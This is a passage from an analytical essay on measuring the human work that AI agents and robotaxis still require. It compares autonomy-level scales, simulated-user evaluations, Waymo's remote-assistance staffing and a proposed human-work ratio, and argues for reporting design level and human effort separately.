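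The weights in the quality score mattered just as much. When Li and Nakahara raised the weight of readability and scale from 0.40 to 0.60, the share of combinations in which the pair won rose to 67%. With the original weights, the analyst alone had a slightly lower average loss than the pair (0.456 against 0.468, where lower is better), and the new weights reversed this order. Leaving out the simulated analysts that always accepted the agent's first proposal also reversed it, and lowered the pair's loss to 0.436.

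AI-only tests miss knowledge retention more completely than any other measure. When the agent kept the analyst's judgements, the number of interventions needed to reach the standard fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When it didn't, the number rose from 1.95 to 2.47. These figures count interventions, not the minutes spent on them. The version without retention was needed for comparison because the later sessions used different stretches of data, which could have been easier. A single-session test would rate the two versions almost equally, although one needs far less help by the fifth session.

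### What can simulated users stand in for?

Simulated users are well suited to testing a measure because researchers know what result to expect. Li and Nakahara varied how readily the simulated analyst accepted proposals, from never to always. The measured rate of accepting bad proposals rose from 0 to 1 and the rate of rejecting good ones fell from 1 to 0, so the measure worked as intended, at least for analysts without expertise. This would be difficult to test with real people, because researchers can't set a person's trust to an exact level such as 0.25. The simulation was also fast, running all 4,980 sessions in 177 seconds on one processor core.

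Simulated users are less suitable for estimating human effort. A program can answer an agent's question at once, without having to recall what it was doing before, and it doesn't get bored after watching for an hour. Researchers can program in a delay, but the results then show only what follows from the delay they assumed. Li and Nakahara chose their simulated analyst's traits rather than fitting them to data about people, and state that their results don't show whether collaboration helps real analysts.

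Language models that play users behave more like people, but may not resemble them closely enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users, and recommend them only for early screening. In Shao and colleagues' work with Collaborative Gym, simulated users left many travel plans unfinished, while real participants finished every task. The conditions differed too much to attribute the gap to the simulation alone, but someone who had only the simulated result might have concluded that collaboration often fails.

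Observations of real people can make simulations more credible. Before building simulated agents, Walker analysed 55 conversations from a radio programme on financial advice and found that about 12% of utterances repeated something already said or implied. Walker then used the simulation to test possible reasons for this repetition. For coding agents, researchers could fit a simulated user to recordings of some developers and use it to predict how many minutes other developers will need with each of several agents. If the simulated user ranks the agents correctly but gets the minutes wrong, it can help researchers select agents for a trial with people but can't replace the trial.

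Kulveit and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, with AI-only tests for basic screening, simulated users while developers are improving a design, and real participants before important deployments. For a first study with people, they propose giving developers real issues from open-source projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns at different times. This would compare autonomous and mixed-initiative work directly, which none of the main timed trials has done. They suggest measures such as the number of issues resolved, the time to resolution and whether reviewers accept the code. To measure total human effort, the study would also have to record the time reviewers spend and the time people spend preparing and checking the AI's work when it runs alone.

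## What should a level of autonomy measure?

Companies and regulators often describe a system by its level of autonomy, a rank on a scale from full human control to none. The main scales base this rank on which actions and decisions belong to the person and which to the machine. They don't measure how much work people still have to do, and two systems at the same level can need very different amounts of it.

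### What the main scales rank

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. At the lowest level, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and waits for approval, and further up it acts first and reports afterwards. At the top, it decides everything and might not report at all.

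Regulators and industry use a similar scale for driving, published by SAE International, an engineering association. Up to level 2, a person drives or supervises constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions but may alert the person to take over. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over within set conditions, such as a particular city. A level 5 car has no such limits.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their levels by the user's role:

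| Level | User's role | What the user does during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

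The running example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. A level 5 agent finds the data, analyses it and delivers a finished report. Someone then has to check the data and analysis, which may take longer than at level 3 because the user had no part in those choices. This check doesn't affect the level, which depends only on the user's role during the run.

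Even a level's name can mislead readers about whether the person or the AI does most of the work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares autonomy scales, Morris and colleagues' level 2 is "AI as a consultant", an AI that helps only when a person calls on it. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

### Is the level a design choice or an ability?

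Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. However, they propose finding an agent's level with a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen threshold, a user gives a little help, such as approving actions, and gives more in each later round until the agent passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

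An agent's level depends on the test's threshold. Suppose an agent scores 70 alone, 85 with approvals and 93 with advice as well. A threshold of 65 puts it at level 5, 80 at level 4 and 90 at level 3, although its design is the same. The test can also contradict the definitions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only switch the agent off, so an agent that lets the user take over does not fit that level, but the test still puts it there if it passes alone.

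An assisted evaluation still comes closer to measuring human effort than the definitions do, because the user records the help they give. In the proposal, this record describes the kind of help, and adding the minutes spent on it would be a small change.

### Why more actions per prompt need not save effort

Since a level doesn't measure effort, researchers might use a number from the agent's logs instead. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model of that name, counts how many actions agents took for each prompt a person wrote. Among 22 participants, the median rose from 11.0 on 7 August to 28.5 on 4 September. Each participant's figure covered the previous seven days.

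An invented example shows how the same rise can go with more human work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions | 110 | 114 |
| Prompts | 10 | 4 |
| Actions per prompt | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| Minutes writing prompts | 10 × 2 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Minutes reviewing the result | 15 | 25 |
| Total human minutes | 35 | 49 |

The ratio of agent actions to human prompts would rise if a person combined several short prompts into a few long ones and discovered more of the problems at the end. It would also rise if the agent took more detours or split its work into smaller steps. If a better agent needed half as many actions for the same job, the ratio would fall without anyone working more.

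The researchers warn against reading the rise as growing autonomy. They think each human judgement now leads to more agent actions. People still made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods, and 56.5% of the agents' main outputs needed substantive revision, though the AI usually made the changes. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Agents overcame it on their own in 23.0% of cases, and people helped in 76.0%. The helpers mostly supplied context or diagnosed the problem, and took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. A count of prompts doesn't measure how much work this help took.

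### How long agents run and what people approve

The length of an agent's runs is no better as a measure of effort. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest runs grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

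The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. Users may have trusted the agent more or given it more ambitious work. From mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so the figure may partly reflect who was using the product. A faster model would also shorten runs without making users more involved, and a run's length doesn't show whether the user was watching.

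The share of actions that involve a person can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of such actions rises. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If a simple task takes 10 actions and a complex one 300, a person is involved in about 9 actions on the simple task and 201 on the complex one. Anthropic's classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

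Approvals are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, because if 93% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will also accept 93%. Researchers could distinguish careful from careless approval by planting some requests that users ought to refuse and recording how long users take to answer each request.

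Many users avoid approval requests altogether, as Anthropic's figures on automatic approval showed. Many of the *Atria Dawn* researchers also switched approvals off so that long runs would not stall. The report attributes this to convenience rather than a deliberate decision about how much authority the agents should have. Switching approvals off saves people time approving actions, but they may spend more time reviewing and repairing the results.

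### The people a passenger doesn't see

A count of interventions can greatly understate the human work an autonomous system uses. When companies test driverless cars, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel. If the driver takes over twice in an eight-hour shift, for ten seconds each time, the log contains two interventions and 20 seconds of manual driving, but the company has used eight hours of human work. Even if the car became ten times as reliable, the company would save none of those hours until it removed the driver.

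Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no driver on board, but they still require some human work. A car that is unsure what to do can ask a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers don't watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can reject their advice. Some staff in the United States can also make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, this had happened only in training.

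On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is one person for every 43 vehicles, including any that were parked or charging. Staff time per ride is a more useful measure. Seventy people on duty around the clock amount to 70 × 168 = 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, whereas a taxi driver works for the whole ride. The staff's active time must be even lower, since they spend part of each shift waiting for requests.

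The fleet has grown since then. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report of roughly 4,000 cars in October. The February staff count appears to be the latest Waymo has disclosed, so the current number of cars per person is unknown. Dividing 4,000 by 70 would combine figures eight months apart. The staff count also excludes the depot workers Stumpf mentions, who clean the cars and plug them in.

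An average can also hide peaks in demand for human help. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. A power cut can therefore produce many requests at once. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point.

The number of cars per worker also depends on rules. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, out of concern for road safety and taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators have since loosened the rule, and the robotaxi company Pony.ai reported one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025. Some of that improvement may be due to the looser rule rather than better cars.

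How often self-driving cars need remote help is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes how seven American companies answered the senator's questions in early 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, while the other companies' staff generally only advise. Remote help can also introduce errors. The report, which is critical of the industry, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

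### A ratio of human work

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose a direct measure of the work people still do. Their subject is personal agents that act for someone over long periods. They add up four kinds of human burden:

*H* = *w*₁ · interventions + *w*₂ · supervision time + *w*₃ · difficulty of decisions + *w*₄ · accountability,

where each *w* is a weight that the evaluator chooses. The human-work ratio is then

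*P* = *H* with the system / *H* when a person does the task without it.

At *P* = 0, the system needs no human work. At *P* = 1, people do as much work as they would without the system, and above 1 they do more. The ratio has no upper limit, so a system that triples people's work scores worse than one that doubles it.

The value of *P* depends on whose work counts. In the earlier invoice example, the agent cut the programmer's time from 60 minutes to 35 but lengthened the review and later maintenance, so the total time rose from 75 minutes to 85. If time is the only burden, *P* is 35/60 ≈ 0.58 for the programmer and 85/75 ≈ 1.13 for everyone involved.

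The weights matter as much, because an evaluator could change the result from a large saving to added work just by changing them. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes of supervision and four interventions with an agent. If interventions have no weight of their own, *P* is 20/60 ≈ 0.33. If each one counts as another 10 minutes for the disruption it causes, *P* is 1. If each counts as 15 minutes, *P* is 1.33.

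To include the value of the result, Wu and colleagues combine the ratio with a score *U*, which covers the benefit to the user minus running costs and lies between −1 and 1:

index = *U* − *λ* · *P*,

where *λ* is the penalty for human work. They subtract because dividing *U* by *P* would reward a harmful agent for adding work. With *U* = −0.2, dividing gives −0.4 if *P* is 0.5 and a better score of −0.1 if *P* is 2. Subtraction with *λ* = 0.1 gives −0.25 and −0.4, which puts the more burdensome agent last.

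*Avatar Intelligence* is a proposal and contains no measurements. Applying its ratio requires the counterfactual time, which is hard to estimate and, for some tasks, does not exist. In *Atria Dawn*, participants said they could not have done their part of 151 of the 455 completed tasks without AI, so the ratio has no denominator for those tasks.

Wu and colleagues also have a scale of autonomy, from L0 to L3. At the top level, "human-out-of-the-loop", people still audit results, settle disputes and update the agent's rules, so *P* can be well above zero.

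### Should the level depend on joint performance?

Levels could be connected with effort by basing them on joint performance, so that a system ranks higher only if people get good results from it with less work. Buyers would then learn from the level how much work remains. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two agents that draft letters, and the present scales put both at the approver level. A doctor needs one minute to approve a letter from the first agent and eight minutes for one from the second. At 40 letters a day, the first takes 40 minutes of the doctor's time and the second more than five hours.

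A regulator could also use a level based on everyone's work, since a company couldn't raise it by moving work from a driver to remote staff. In Senator Markey's report, frequent remote help counts against a company's claim that its cars are autonomous.

The drawback is that the level would vary with the user, as any joint score does. If an experienced doctor needs one minute per letter and a new one needs four, the same agent could have two levels in one clinic. Anthropic describes autonomy as depending on the model, the user and the product's design. Some systems even adjust their autonomy to the user on purpose. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a robot controller by Milliken and Milliken that infers the user's expertise and sets its level of autonomy accordingly.

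Measured human effort can also be low because people have stopped checking. A doctor who approves each letter after five seconds finishes all 40 in under four minutes. If the quality score depends on the doctor's approvals, it will be perfect as well. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about their approver level, where bored users may rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes. An independent check of the letters would expose the problem, but some errors appear only months later, after the agent has been assigned its level.

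A more basic objection is that permission and effort matter for different decisions. Suppose one agent can transfer money freely and another needs a five-second approval for each transfer. They require almost the same human effort, so a level based on joint performance could treat them alike. But the approval lets an attentive user stop a wrong payment, so a bank deciding what an agent may do needs to know whether approval is required.

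### Reporting the design and the effort separately

The better option is to keep the level as a fact about the design and to publish quality and human effort measured at that level. An invented report for the invoice agent might look like this:

| | Approver setting | Observer setting |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone | Edit code but not merge it | Edit and merge code |
| Changes still correct after three months | 97% | 92% |
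| User's minutes per change | 16 | 6 |
| Other people's minutes per change | 8 | 22 |
| Total human minutes | 24 | 28 |

The observer setting has the higher level of autonomy and takes less of the user's time, but it needs more human work in total and produces worse results, which a single rank would hide. Separate rows for beginners and experienced users would account for differences in skill, and the share of planted errors that users caught would show whether they were still checking.

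The autonomy certificates proposed by Feng and colleagues could supply the first row. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and surroundings, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. The measurements would need a date and a description of the users, because the results can change while the agent stays the same.

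An assisted evaluation could supply much of the rest because it already tests an agent with increasing amounts of help. Researchers could publish the quality of the results and the minutes of human effort for every round, instead of only the level of help at which the agent first passes. They would need different people in each round and would have to track the results after delivery to include later repairs.

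People may not use the setting that a developer certifies, as with Claude Code's approvals. The report should therefore state what share of use occurs at each setting, and measure the common ones.

For Waymo's service in February, such a report could have stated that the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, remote staff advise them on request, and this takes at most about 29 staff hours per 1,000 rides. To work out how much of that time staff spent helping cars, regulators would also need the number of requests and the length of each.
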